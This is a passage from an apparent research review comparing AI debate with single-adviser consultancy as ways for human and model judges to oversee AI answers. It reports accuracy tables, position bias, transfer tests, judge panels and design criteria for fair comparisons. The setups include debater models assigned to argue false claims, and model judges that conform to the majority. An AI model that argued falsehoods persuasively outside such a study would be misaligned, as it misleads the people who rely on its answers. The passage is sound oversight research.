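Each pair had a true statement and a false one, and each statement fit a broader belief that was also true or false. For instance, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft is more likely to accept the false statement that the United States funded research into supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and gave up. The true statement is that it banned such flights, restricting an existing market. Both debaters were Claude Opus 4.5, and each had to argue consistently from its side's broader belief. The debater with the false statement therefore had to deny that airlines had ever flown supersonic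 aircraft, while its opponent could mention Concorde.

Participants stated their broader belief, chose one of the two specific statements and rated their confidence. They then saw a debate or a consultancy and chose again. Accuracy rose significantly with debate, from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), and fell slightly with consultancy, though not significantly. In the debate condition, 19 of 92 people switched to the right answer and 4 switched away from it, compared with 16 and 18 of the 80 people in consultancy. Consultancy still raised average confidence by 16 points, compared with 10 for debate.

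These tests compare each group with its own starting point, not debate directly with consultancy. The two groups' final accuracy differs by 9 points, with a margin of error of about 15, so chance could explain the difference. Their changes in accuracy differ by 19 points, with a margin of about 17. That looks like stronger evidence, but the debate group's low starting accuracy may explain some of the difference.

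The share of judges who held the true broader belief also differed, at about 60% in the consultancy group and 51% in the debate group. The table separates the judges by belief and adds the results for Claude Sonnet 4, which received a true or false belief in its instructions.

| Judges | Broader belief | Debate | Consultancy | Debate advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | True | 70.2% | 58.3% | 11.9 points |
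| People | False | 44.4% | 34.4% | 10.1 points |
| People | All | 57.6% | 48.8% | 8.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | True | 93.4% | 75.0% | 18.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | False | 8.1% | 21.0% | −12.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | All | 50.8% | 48.0% | 2.8 points |

For human judges, debate's overall advantage is smaller than its advantage in either group, because a larger share of consultancy judges started with a helpful belief. If both protocols had debate's mix of starting beliefs, the advantage would be 11 points. Each separate human figure has a margin of error of about 20 points, so the example is better evidence for balancing the groups than for the size of debate's benefit.

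With Sonnet as the judge, debate had an average advantage of 2.8 points, but the results for judges given a true belief and judges given a false one differed by much more than that. Debate pushed Sonnet further towards whichever belief it had received, while consultancy pulled both groups towards 50%. If 80% of the judges had received the true belief, the same measurements would give debate an advantage of about 12 points.

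Other models responded differently. The next table shows accuracy when they received no belief. All the judges date from 2024 or 2025.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | +5.6 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.0 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 points |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | −1.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | −6.3 points |
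| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | −9.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | −11.6 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 points |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were significant after the team corrected for multiple tests. When judges received beliefs, debate did significantly raise the average accuracy of GPT-4o, from 54% to 61%, and of Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 50% to 60%. The team ran consultancy only with Sonnet, so these results show whether debate changed a judge's accuracy but don't compare debate with a lone adviser.

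Much of the small models' drop in accuracy came from a bias toward whichever argument came first. Llama was right in 83% of debates when the correct argument came first and 42% when it came second. Gemma's figures were 68% and 27%. An experimenter who always put the correct argument first would have concluded that debate helped Llama.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Most of the models could already answer most of the questions correctly. Those given a false belief were told to judge from that perspective, but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false belief may have been following the first part of that instruction rather than failing to understand the arguments.

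### Did the correction carry over?

The team also tested whether a debate about one claim improves judgments of another claim on the same topic. For example, a judge might read the debate about the supersonic ban and then answer a question about an accident in 2000. Accuracy was 50.6% on the original questions before the debate and 58.4% on the new ones after it. The team concludes that the benefit appears to transfer.

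The evidence of transfer is weak. The test against chance gave p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests. This doesn't rule out transfer, because the correction can raise the p-value of a modest result to 1. Without the correction, 52 correct answers out of 89 would give a p-value of about 0.14, which still isn't significant.

People who answered about the same claim had a final score of 57.6%, and people who answered about a different one had 58.4%. This similarity is part of the argument for transfer, but the confidence interval for the difference extends 15 points in one direction and 13 in the other. Debate's gain on the original claims was only 16 points, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no transfer to full transfer.

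The questions asked before and after the debate also differed, and some of the later ones may have been easier. A fairer test would give the later questions to two similar groups, one that had read the debate and one that had not.

### Panels of three to seven judges

The human panels in this study were partly put together afterwards, by grouping people who had read the same debate into threes and counting their separate votes. The majority vote was 43.1% accurate before the debate and 62.5% accurate after it. Individual judges in a largely overlapping set of sessions were 61.3% accurate after debate, so most of the improvement came from the debate and very little from voting.

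Some of these votes came from participants who discussed the question after the debate. In one version of the experiment, they did so in groups of two to four, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy had risen from 52.0% to 63.0% during the debate and was 62.2% after the discussion. Their average confidence kept rising, from 66 to 71. When people instead deliberated with two language models that argued for opposite answers, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that chance could easily explain.

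In the all-model panels, the team gave either the true or the false belief to a narrow majority of each panel. Panels of three split 2 to 1, and panels of seven split 4 to 3. Every judge in the table is Claude Sonnet 4 unless noted.

| Panel and decision | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | – |
| Seven, majority vote | 52.5% | 56.3% | – |
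| Three, confidence-weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% | – |
| Seven, confidence-weighted vote | 63.1% | 62.1% | – |
| Three, individual verdicts | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Seven, individual verdicts | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Three, required to agree | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Three, different models, individual verdicts | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Seven, different models, individual verdicts | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

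The seven-judge weighted vote scored 63.1% before the judges read the debate and 62.1% afterward. Weighting by confidence helped these panels, but reading the debate did not improve the weighted vote.

Simple voting was right about 50% of the time partly because, by design, half the panels had a majority with the false belief, and judges mostly voted as instructed. With three judges, the vote was right 95% of the time when the majority had the true belief and 12% when it had the false one. Moving from a 2-to-1 split to a 4-to-3 split does little to weaken that pattern. The result is a good warning about shared errors, but it doesn't show that larger panels are useless when judges make independent mistakes.

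Requiring agreement did harm because minority judges often gave in to the majority. In panels of three identical models, 54% of minority judges switched during the discussion, compared with 5% of majority judges. Using different models made discussion more helpful, and the gain for panels of seven was significant. Those judges also received different demographic personas, so the team can't tell whether the models or the personas were responsible. The team did not test panels in consultancy, so these results don't show how a panel changes the debate advantage.

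### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

The simplest comparison gives similar judges the same questions in both protocols, in random order or with random assignment. Several details can still favour one side:

- Judges need equal pay, instructions, practice and feedback. In the study by Carro and colleagues, average pay was £11.48 an hour in consultancy and £16.93 in debate on the same claims.
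- The two groups need the same mixture of prior beliefs, and the results should show accuracy separately for each belief.
- Advisers should be the same model, with the same sources and comparable effort spent on improving their arguments. If the experimenter trains them, each protocol needs advisers trained for that protocol.
- The total amount of argument should match. Judges also need the same chance to question advisers, even though interaction made no measurable difference to debate in Khan's experiment.
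- The experimenter should fix how often the model's preferred answer is right and report accuracy separately for right and wrong choices.
- Any prompt, vote or training given to the debate judge should go to the consultancy judge as well, with equal effort to tune it for each protocol.

Including a judge with no adviser would show whether either protocol helps. Adding double consultancy would show how much of the benefit comes from hearing two cases.

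Testing whether a change to the judge affects the debate advantage requires four groups: debate and consultancy, each with and without the change. If accuracy is about 85% in debate and 75% in consultancy, an experiment would need about 2,000 separate verdicts in each group, or 8,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change in the advantage. Khan and colleagues' main human test had 953 verdicts. Model judges can reread saved transcripts, which reduces the number of verdicts needed, but the result would apply to people only if the change affected their verdicts in the same way.
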